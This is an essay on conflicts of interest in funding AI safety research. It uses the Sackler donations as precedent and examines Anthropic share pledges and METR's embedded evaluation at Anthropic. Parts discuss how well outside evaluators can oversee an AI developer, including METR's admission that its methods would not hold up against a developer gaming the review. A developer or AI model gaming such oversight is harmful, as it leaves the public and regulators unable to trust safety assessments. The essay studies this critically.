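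Lightcone has since turned to its readers for donations. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised towards a goal of $2 million. Many of the donors use the website they are funding, and no single one of them could withdraw as much support as Moskovitz did. But Lightcone relied on two more patrons before it turned to its readers. McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, each gave $1 million to keep it going in 2023.

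Musk had asked for control of OpenAI and been refused. Within two years of his leaving the board, OpenAI had accepted Microsoft as a backer and found far more money than it had lost. Microsoft expected a financial return. Unlike a donor, who normally has no share in a charity, it received a stake in the company and an interest in its profits.

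## Does it matter how the patron became rich?

The source of a fortune can matter for two reasons. If the business behind it harmed people, a gift may make the owners look more respectable and make the recipient reluctant to mention the harm. If the patron still owns the business, research about it can make the patron richer or poorer.

Both problems arose with the Sackler family. Some of the Sacklers ran Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. The drug helped start an addiction crisis that has killed hundreds of thousands of people. Purdue's misleading marketing led to a criminal conviction in 2007 and more than $600 million in fines and other payments. The family also gave millions of dollars to universities and scientific bodies, including two that taught or advised on pain treatment.

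### Tufts University

Tufts University received about $15 million from the Sackler family and Purdue Pharma after 1980. In 2019 its president asked Donald Stern, a former federal prosecutor, to review the relationship. Stern and another lawyer, Sanford Remz, read thousands of documents and interviewed 33 people, according to IR Global's *Tufts University to Remove Sackler Name from Medical School Facilities and Programs*. They found no sign that Purdue or the family had made funding conditional on particular results, and no clear breach of the university's rules. But they did find that the donors had influenced the university, as the student newspaper, The Tufts Daily, described in detail in *Report reveals loose conflict-of-interest policies, deference to donors benefitted Purdue Pharma* (2019).

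In 1999 Purdue began funding a master's programme at Tufts in pain research, education and policy. It paid $330,000 a year at first, and the contract gave it a seat on the steering committee and a chance to help develop the courses. David Haddox, a Purdue vice-president who promoted opioid painkillers, lectured in two required courses until 2018. Stern and Remz thought Tufts would probably not have appointed him without Purdue's money. One of his lectures on opioids did not address addiction, and it covered the side effects of other drugs but not those of the class that includes OxyContin. Haddox always disclosed his employer, so students could treat his views with caution, but they could not tell from this what he had left out.

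The programme's director, Daniel Carr, is a less clear case. He appeared in a Purdue newspaper advertisement in 2002 and looked for ways to work with the company against "opioidphobia", which he considered an irrational fear of prescribing opioids for chronic pain. But Carr held his views on treating pain before the programme existed, so Purdue may have found someone who already agreed with it. The investigators called the advertisement inappropriate, though Tufts had no rule against it at the time.

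The inquiry also found what looks like self-censorship, which would have benefited Purdue without the company having to ask. When the medical school was choosing a book for all its new students to read for the 2015–16 academic year, someone suggested *Dreamland*, which examines Purdue's part in the opioid crisis. The investigators, Stern and Remz, concluded that the school rejected it "in significant part" to avoid controversy over its ties to Purdue and the Sacklers. The dean disputed this, saying someone had mentioned the book in a short discussion but nobody was really considering it.

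Tufts also gave an honorary degree in 2013 to Raymond Sackler, Purdue's former chairman, and four months later his foundation pledged more money. The investigators thought his family's donations had "undoubtedly affected" how closely the university examined his background.

Nonprofit Quarterly quotes the inquiry's conclusion that Purdue had exercised influence "in a few particular instances". Those instances concern teaching, honours and publicity, and none involves a changed research result. The effect on patients was probably small, since very few of the programme's graduates can prescribe drugs. Massachusetts alleged in a lawsuit that Purdue saw the programme as a model for influencing other medical schools. If so, the company expected more from its money than Stern and Remz could show it had received.

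### The National Academies

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advise the US government, which supplies about 70 per cent of their budget. Between 2000 and 2017 the National Academy of Sciences accepted about $19 million from members of the Sackler family. During those years the Academies produced official advice on pain and opioids.

In 2011 a National Academies panel estimated that 100 million Americans had chronic pain. Drug companies used the figure to persuade doctors to prescribe more opioids, and Purdue's lawyers cited it in their response to a Senate inquiry. The federal public health agency later put the number between 17 million and 52 million. Two of the panel's members had significant financial ties to Purdue, according to Artdaily's *National Academies members demand answers about Sacklers donations*, which reprints a New York Times article.

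The evidence does not support the conclusion that Sackler money bought the estimate. The National Academies replied in their *Statement on New York Times Article Regarding Sackler Family Donations to NAS* (2023) that they had never used the money for an advisory study on these subjects. The National Academy of Medicine (2023) listed what the gifts had paid for, including a research prize, lectures, and part of a project on editing human genes. The National Institutes of Health paid for the entire 2011 report. Two health economists produced the estimate from a national survey, and it was consistent with an earlier international study, in which 43 per cent of American adults had experienced some chronic pain condition in the previous year. Such a broad definition of chronic pain may explain the high number better than Purdue's influence does.

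Both statements also stressed that the Sacklers had given to the Academy of Sciences and not to the Academy of Medicine. This part of the defence is weaker, because the Academy of Medicine, then called the Institute of Medicine, was part of the Academy of Sciences when it wrote the 2011 report. Its rules on conflicts of interest also seem to have been too narrow, because it found that none of the panel's 19 members had a conflict. Senator Ron Wyden criticised an opioid panel formed in 2016 over some members' links to Purdue, and the panel went ahead after the Academies replaced four people.

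If Purdue influenced the Academies' advice, it most likely did so through panellists with ties to the company. The Sackler family's gifts played no visible part, but they did damage the Academy's reputation. In October 2017 two members, the social scientist Robert Hauser and the economist Angus Deaton, urged the Academy to dissociate itself from the Sacklers. An official replied within four minutes that the governing council had already discussed the matter. The Academy stopped using the money in 2019 but kept it, and in 2023 more than 75 members demanded an explanation. In 2024 the Academy asked a court for permission to spend about $30 million of Sackler funds on other work, The Culture Newspaper reported. A spokesman for Raymond Sackler's family said they would have agreed to this if asked.

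About $5 million of the gifts came from Jillian Sackler, whose husband, Arthur, died years before OxyContin went on sale. The Academy still wanted to remove the Sackler name from those funds, because a patron's reputation can become a problem even when the link to the harmful product is remote.

### Fortunes tied to Anthropic

Pain treatment was a small part of the work at Tufts and the Academies, but AI safety researchers mostly study the products of a few companies in which some of their patrons own shares. Much of this wealth is tied to Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough.

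Several of the field's patrons were among Anthropic's first investors. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round, a $124 million round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also took part. Tallinn has described his investments in AI companies as a way to gain a voice on safety and to replace investors who care less about it. Even if those are his only reasons, he has more to give away when the companies do well.

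*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article reporting that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Their spokesman said they did not want to profit personally from selling the shares, which would now be worth billions of dollars. He declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check who controls it, whether it has sold any shares, or whose research it supports.

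After the transfer, Moskovitz and Tuna cannot profit personally from the shares, but their giving remains exposed to the share price until the nonprofit sells its stake. If the shares double, the nonprofit can make larger grants, and to people who have spent years giving money away, that may matter nearly as much as their own wealth. Any organisation the nonprofit supports would also have an interest in the share price, even though its staff never owned a share.

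Anthropic's seven founders have a much larger stake and have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. They had made the pledge by January 2026, when Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that each founder was worth $3.7 billion. The percentage has not changed since, but the dollar value of the pledged shares has risen more than fivefold.

| Date in 2026 | Basis for the value | Value of the 80 per cent |
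|---|---|---|
| January | Forbes estimate of each founder's wealth | about $21bn |
| February | Company valuation of $380bn | about $38bn |
| October | Latest private share price | nearly $80bn |
| 18 November | Listing price of $83 a share | $112bn |

The February figure comes from Transformer, the October figure from *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), and the November figure from *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The pledge is not legally binding. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company, in its filing with the US securities regulator, described the founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders may also have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. Even if they keep the pledge in full, they will retain about $28 billion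 at the listing price, or $4 billion each, so they will still have a very large personal interest in the company.

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its share donation programme. For each share that a longer-serving employee pledges, the company adds three of its own, and for newer staff it adds one. TechCrunch, a technology news site, estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with about $53 billion more. Most of this money will not reach charities until at least spring 2027, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before then. Some will pass through donor-advised funds, which can hide where it came from, so readers of a research group's report may not know that Anthropic staff helped to pay for it.

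In October, Anthropic announced a third source of money, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 846.8 million shares, or 5 per cent of the company, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the payout and disclosure rules for private foundations do not apply. In AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, said that "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's work and not to use its shares for lobbying or political gifts.

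The fund's value could rise faster than the share price. Anthropic's board may add another 2 per cent of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50 per cent above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported was the listing price. If the shares reached $124.50, 50 per cent above the listing price, and the board added the full amount, the fund would grow from 5 to 7 per cent of the company and be worth 2.1 times as much (1.4 × 1.5). Organisations hoping for its grants would then gain more from Anthropic's success than ordinary shareholders would.

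At the closing price on 23 November, the fund, the staff pledges and the matching shares were together worth about $144 billion. If donors spent 1 per cent of that on AI safety in a year, they would spend about $1.4 billion, two and a half times the total Manifund recorded for the whole field in 2025. But much of the money may go elsewhere. According to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Anthropic says its own safety research will continue inside the company and suggests that the fund might address AI's effects on jobs. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for large gifts from the staff.

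Some of the money that goes to AI safety will probably pass through Coefficient Giving. Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be a main channel for AI fortunes. Berger has said he does not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Even so, an organisation that Coefficient funds with Facebook money today could depend on Anthropic's share price in a few years without changing funders.

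### What happens to grants when the shares fall?

The effect of a falling share price on a grantee depends on how much of the foundation's wealth is in the company and how much of the grantee's income comes from the foundation. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion, of which 60 per cent is in one company's shares, and gives away 5 per cent of its assets each year, or $50 million. If the shares halve while its other assets keep their value, the $600 million stake falls to $300 million. The foundation then has $700 million, so its grants fall to $35 million, a cut of 30 per cent. A research group with a $10 million budget, half of it from the foundation, would receive $3.5 million where it had received $5 million. It would lose 15 per cent of its income:

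0.5 (share of income from the foundation) × 0.6 (share of the foundation's wealth in the company) × 0.5 (fall in the share price) = 0.15

This assumes that the foundation cuts every grant equally, but it may already have promised some of the money. If $20 million of the $50 million is committed in long-term grants, the whole $15 million cut has to come from the other $30 million. Grants awaiting renewal would shrink by half on average, and a group that relies on such a grant for half its income would lose 25 per cent of its total income.

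A second source of money may not help if it depends on the same shares. Suppose the other half of the group's income comes from the company's employees, who give a fixed number of shares each year. When the share price halves, so does the value of those gifts, and the group loses 40 per cent of its income (15 per cent from the foundation and 25 per cent from the employees). Its accounts would show many separate donors, even though the same fall in price would reduce all their gifts.

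A foundation that keeps its shares also becomes more exposed to the company as the share price rises. If the shares in the example double, the stake grows to $1.2 billion, or 75 per cent of the foundation's $1.6 billion in assets. The OpenAI Foundation is close to the extreme. If its stake in OpenAI lost half its value, it could afford only about half as much in grants.

Large price swings are realistic. Anthropic's shares fell 21 per cent, from $111.50 at the open on their first day to $87.64 at the close on their third. A foundation with 60 per cent of its assets in the company would have lost about 13 per cent of its wealth on paper. It could soften the effect by basing each year's grants on its average assets over several years. In the original example, a three-year average would spread the 30 per cent cut over three years, giving grantees time to find other money but not preventing the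 loss.

TNW argues that if AI shares fall, the budget for scrutinising AI will shrink just as the case for scrutiny grows. Whether that case grows depends on why shares fall. After a serious accident, researchers might have more to investigate and less money. But if investors sold because AI systems had turned out less capable than expected, the danger might have shrunk too. A price war between AI companies could cut their profits without making their systems any safer, so a fall in shares is a poor guide to how much research the field needs.

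### Would exposure soften criticism or reward alarm?

For most research, grantees have little direct financial incentive to go easy on a company whose shares fund their salaries. Suppose the group in the example publishes a report so damaging that it lowers the share price by 1 per cent, which would be a remarkable effect for one report on a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The group would lose 0.3 per cent of its income, or $30,000. It would have more reason to fear offending company employees who might otherwise donate.

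The incentive is much stronger when a proposal would restrict the company's business. A government-imposed pause on training more powerful models could reduce Anthropic's value far more than any report about Claude, so a patron with a stake in Anthropic has the most to lose from groups such as PauseAI US. This makes Holly Elmore's accusation that Coefficient refuses to fund the group for Anthropic's sake somewhat more plausible, but it does not show that Coefficient acted on that incentive.

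Moskovitz's public statements count somewhat against Elmore. As Anthropic went public, he told The New York Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". A slowdown could cost the nonprofit that received his shares a great deal of money. But his statement puts little of that money at risk unless someone acts on it. A large grant to a group campaigning for a slowdown would be better evidence that the shares do not affect his giving.

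Transformer expects groups that argue for halting AI development, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to receive little of the money from Anthropic share sales. It expects more to go to groups that test models, do alignment research or write moderate policy proposals. Most of these gifts have yet to be made. Transformer also expects groups that openly oppose AI regulation to miss out, so donors may simply be choosing groups that share their beliefs.

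Anthropic has acknowledged the possible conflict through Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 revision of its rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities. The new rules provide for outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky wrote that many employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might act as reviewers. A nonprofit that owned no Anthropic shares could appear to meet the rule even if its largest donors held most of their wealth in those shares. Some evaluators already restrict whose money they take. The people involved are closely connected. Karnofsky himself co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

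Exposure could also push research the other way, towards alarm. Anthropic's reputation for safety is part of what it sells. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a company spokesperson says Anthropic wants to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". If research convinces customers and governments that AI is dangerous, customers may prefer the developer they think is most careful, and governments may require tests that Anthropic already runs and its rivals would have to start. Anthropic gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards. The gift is consistent with sincere concern and with an expectation that regulation will hurt Anthropic's competitors more.

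However, while a finding that careful developers can manage a serious danger may be good for Anthropic's business, a finding that nobody can build such systems safely would threaten Anthropic along with its rivals. Together, the two incentives favour research that presents AI as very dangerous, rival companies as careless, and better testing as the remedy. Many researchers hold roughly those views for reasons unrelated to money, so finding them in a grantee's work is weak evidence of a patron's influence. A fairer test would compare how exposed and unexposed groups describe the same fault in Claude and in a rival's model. Without that comparison, a critic could attribute a mild report to deference to Anthropic and an alarming one to promotion of its brand.

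So far there is little sign that people in AI safety have generally gone quiet about Anthropic. Nolan reports that prominent people in the field broke openly with the company before its stock market listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks, said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic over safety in September. But people who have already quit, or who do not expect Anthropic money, can speak more freely than a research group awaiting a grant. Most employees also cannot give away their shares yet, so the stronger test will come after large gifts begin.

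### Do insiders make better patrons?

People who work at AI companies may know better than outside donors which safety problems matter. They see how developers train and test models, and can often tell whether a research proposal would work on a real system. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford who has sharply criticised effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic employees using their money to improve their own industry. He called them "very smart and morally motivated" and expected most to honour their pledges.

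Wenar was less hopeful about paying people to hold one's own company to account. He thought competitive pressure would be hard to resist without industry-wide accountability. These views are consistent, because an employee can be an excellent judge of technical research and still be the wrong person to fund a review of the company. Choosing between two methods for detecting deception in AI models requires technical knowledge, and the donor may have no stake in which one works, but a donor who chooses the people deciding whether Claude is safe to release has a stake in their decision.

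Kat Rosqueta, who directs a centre on philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, warned that people who have worked hard in one part of the technology industry have often had little time to understand the issues facing the wider community. An Anthropic engineer may know how a safety test works but have no special insight into whether governments should permit the model being tested. Many staff at the organisations monitoring Anthropic already share its employees' worldview, so money from those employees could strengthen that view even if the donors never thought about the share price.

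Insiders can contribute what they know without paying for the research. Coxon took his knowledge of Anthropic with him when he resigned. A funder can ask current employees for technical advice and let someone else choose the grants. Tufts could have invited Haddox to explain Purdue's position and asked a doctor with no ties to the company to teach the students about addiction.

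## Can evaluators be independent when investors in AI companies fund their field?

METR takes no money from the AI companies whose models it tests. Its critics object that some of its money comes from people who have invested in those companies, and that its staff depend on the companies in other ways. The dispute intensified in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic let a METR team work inside the company and then removed much of the evidence from the team's report. Readers who cannot check the evidence have to decide how much to trust the evaluator.

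### METR's donors and its rules on gifts

METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Its first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, the group raised about $38 million for joint work by METR and the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR.

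METR's donors now also include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute, pooled funds such as Longview's, and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It receives grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, a large sum for an organisation of about 35 people. But METR's public list of donors gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot work out how much it would lose if a donor left.

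METR has become stricter about whose money it takes. It used to be open to gifts from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Under that rule, a fall in one company's shares could still have removed a large part of METR's income. METR's *Why donate?* now states that it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, the ones that build the most advanced models. The words "at the direction of" also rule out an employee's gift through a donor-advised fund. The ban costs METR access to the money that Anthropic's staff have pledged to give away.

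The restriction on donations to METR does not cover everyone with a stake in AI companies. An early investor who never worked at Anthropic can still give to METR. An Anthropic engineer can give to a pooled fund whose managers later choose METR, since the engineer did not direct the money there.

The companies also give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they measure and sell the use of their models. An evaluator needs to use a model to test it, but METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, for which it would otherwise have to buy them.

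*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test that METR's conflict of interest policy sets for its risk assessments. METR records every potential conflict of the staff involved and what those people contributed, then asks whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading the record. METR promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. The test is demanding because it depends on how the work looks to outsiders, but METR's own staff have to guess what those outsiders would think.

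### METR's work inside Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued earlier in 2026 for compulsory testing by outside experts. The Decoder reported that he wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that every frontier company, without waiting for a law, give embedded evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess both finished models and the training process. Amodei named METR as an example, compared the idea to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to it.

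Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team embedded access. The team's six members received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it could require them to redact sensitive information.

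METR had already started work at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay. It wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research, since models that help to build better models could make progress very hard to control. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

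METR published its answer on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Anthropic's version of a standard index of AI capabilities showed a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

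Outsiders can only partly check an evaluator's independence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Under an approach METR had published on 14 October, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It therefore included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard even to describe.

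This right to disclose prevents a company from misleading readers by removing all the evidence that points one way. But readers still cannot judge whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence well, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers had less to take on trust in METR's earlier study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

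Many readers accepted the November estimate anyway. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it "updated many towards shorter timelines" for AI that improves itself. Evaluators' donors, friends and job prospects matter much more when most of the evidence behind a report is secret than when it is public and a sceptic can check it.

### Which criticisms are about patrons?

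Soon after Amodei's essay appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove. In November, Joe Bak-Coleman, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on industry influence in technology research, responded to an open letter on embedded evaluation from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. The letter called on AI companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent", and Bak-Coleman doubted that the Forum's own members met that description.

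Gyges and Bak-Coleman both treat money, friendship and access as parts of one problem, but these parts have different remedies. Changing METR's patrons would address only some of the parts.

| Criticism | Where the pressure would come from | Would different patrons remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some donors have invested in Anthropic | Patrons | Yes |
| METR uses free tokens | AI companies | Only if the patrons paid for the tokens |
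| Anthropic can end METR's access | Anthropic | No |
| Staff move between companies, funders and evaluators | Past and future employers | No |
| Staff have friends at AI companies and share a building with some of their employees | Friends and colleagues | Only the shared building |

Gyges's complaint about size is a separate one, because a small team may be independent and still miss things. Gyges exaggerates in joking that METR's model evaluators could barely fill a poker table, as METR lists 25 technical staff. But a team of six cannot watch over a company with thousands of staff, and can only look into a few questions at a time.

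### How METR's money connects to Anthropic

Gyges traces METR's money to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving. Many of the facts it cites are right. Coefficient's main patron, Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic, and Coefficient's former chief executive, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. Coefficient also funded the Alignment Research Center while METR was part of it.

These facts connect Coefficient to Anthropic and to METR's former parent, but they do not show that Coefficient funds METR now. METR does not name Coefficient among its donors, and Gyges accepts that METR seems to have mostly cut that tie. Gyges compares the arrangement to an audit in which one of the auditor's executives has married the client's sister. Karnofsky did marry Amodei's sister, but he was an executive of a funder, not of METR.

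Gyges's most specific claim is that METR recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that METR would get it, but admits having no proof. When METR announced its joint project with RAND, it credited the Audacious Project, and Coefficient was not among the Audacious Project members it named. Gyges may mean a different grant. Even if the claim is correct, $10 million is only a seventh of what METR raised in the six months to August 2026.

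The critics have better evidence in METR's own list of supporters, which includes Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These distribute money from two other early investors in Anthropic, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. Jane Street has also invested in Anthropic, although the gifts to METR came from individuals there, not the firm. So people with a past or present financial interest in Anthropic help fund METR, even though Anthropic and its staff do not. Nobody outside METR knows how much of METR's funding they provide.

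It is less clear that these donors would want METR to judge Anthropic leniently. Tallinn wants limits on AI, so METR's staff would please him more by exaggerating the danger than by hiding it. His beliefs are therefore more likely to influence METR than his shares are. In describing its mission, METR warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and several of its donors give money because of the same concern. Evaluators and donors who share that worry may interpret ambiguous evidence in the same way, and the evidence at Anthropic was often ambiguous.

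Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some of these billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and replies that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. He asks, in effect, whether we would trust an evaluator of BP and Shell if charities tied to the oil industry paid for it. Most people probably would not, so the comparison is fair as a point about perceived independence. It is a weaker guide to actual bias, since oil investors do not usually campaign for limits on drilling.

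### Access that only the company can give

METR can replace a donor, but only Anthropic can show it Anthropic's private data. This is dependence in Pfeffer and Salancik's sense, and funding from patrons with no links to the industry would not change it. METR therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even when writing about the company's mistakes.

Gyges writes that METR's staff must know they "can simply be kicked out". Anthropic's public commitments don't rule this out. In September the company signed a White House accord promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but that promise doesn't require it to keep any particular one.

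Removing METR would hurt Anthropic, however, because few organisations have the necessary skills and an expulsion soon after a critical report would be hard to explain. METR's protection will weaken as Anthropic finds other evaluators. The company already works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture, and it has begun talks with Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company pays Accenture directly, while saying that pooled or government money would be better. METR also has other companies to study, so it could continue if Anthropic shut it out.

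In its October announcement, Anthropic said that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating or depend on it financially or operationally. METR refuses company money, which helps it meet the financial requirement. The operational requirement is hard for any embedded evaluator to meet, because the team uses the company's equipment and learns only what the company allows. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

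### Jobs and friendships

AI companies want to hire the same people who can evaluate advanced models, at salaries that METR finds hard to match. One member of METR's November team was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) examines AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, which includes a checklist. One item covers whether any of the evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. METR correctly answered no, because someone discussing a job at Anthropic does not yet work there, and it disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report. But the checklist omits job talks, which are an obvious source of pressure. A person hoping for an offer from Anthropic has a more direct reason to please the company than a person whose salary comes partly from Jaan Tallinn.

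The same question does not cover people who have recently left a company. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, which then credited Cunningham with work on the *Frontier Risk Report*, a study of OpenAI and other companies. The checklist for that report did not mention the earlier job. Scientific journals usually ask about competing interests from the recent past. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, asks about the previous 48 months.

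AEF-1 also barely addresses competitors. It bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman points out that it does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Investing in a firm is not the same as controlling it, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic directs Goodfire's work. The standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the arrangement.

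On Bak-Coleman's reading, AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and this is the gap that matters most for patrons. A reader of METR's report on Anthropic would have to know already that Schmidt and Tallinn were early investors. AEF-1 does contain a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, which is broader than its checklist. A conscientious evaluator would therefore mention a job offer or a donor's shares, but a careless one could leave them out and still answer every specific question truthfully.

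Friendships between evaluators and AI company staff are harder to record on a checklist. In an earlier report, METR said that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges quotes this disclosure and approves of its candour, but suggests that it understates the problem. Readers cannot tell how worried to be, because "strong social ties" could mean anything from a regular lunch to a shared home.

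### What the law requires of auditors

Gyges argues that METR's staff would probably have to recuse themselves if they were accountants auditing Anthropic. American rules for auditors of listed companies are stricter than METR's on personal conflicts of interest but looser on payment.

| | Auditor of a US listed company | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company, through a committee of its board | METR's donors |
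| Shares in the company | The firm, the audit team and their spouses may not own any | Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators should hold none |
| Job talks during the work | The person has to leave the audit | One evaluator was in talks, and METR disclosed it |
| Ending the arrangement | The company can dismiss the auditor, but must report disagreements publicly and hire another | Anthropic has promised to use evaluators, but no law obliges it to |
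| Checks on the work | A regulator can inspect the auditor's files | No regulator has this role |

The general legal test resembles the one in METR's policy. An auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. The difference is that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, can overrule an accounting firm that declares itself independent. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle charges that two of its partners had grown too close to people at companies they audited, one through friendship and the other through a romance. Gyges is therefore right that such ties can disqualify an auditor, but wrong to suggest that prison is the normal result.

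Cunningham's case would look better under these rules than Bak-Coleman's account implies. Someone who leaves a company for an accounting firm may not audit any period in which they worked there. The *Frontier Risk Report* covered February and March 2026, after Cunningham had left OpenAI, so the move alone would not have disqualified Cunningham. But Cunningham would have had to give up any remaining financial interest in OpenAI.

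Secrecy like that around METR's redactions also exists in financial auditing, where investors normally see a short opinion from the auditor and never see the working papers behind it. They can rely on that opinion partly because a regulator can open the files and penalise bad work. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can do the same for the November assessment. Giving an official inspector access to the redacted evidence would address more of the critics' concerns than finding new donors would.

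Amodei's comparison with banking fails for a similar reason. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot remove them. The same is true of the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, whom Bak-Coleman sees as the model for embedded evaluators. Gyges concludes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. That fairly describes the September proposal but leaves out Amodei's earlier call for compulsory testing backed by a government agency.

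### Has METR published findings that its hosts or patrons would dislike?

METR's best evidence against the charge that it is captive is its record. In May 2026 it published a review (METR, 2026) of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it.

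METR did agree that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what METR had objected to before Anthropic responded.

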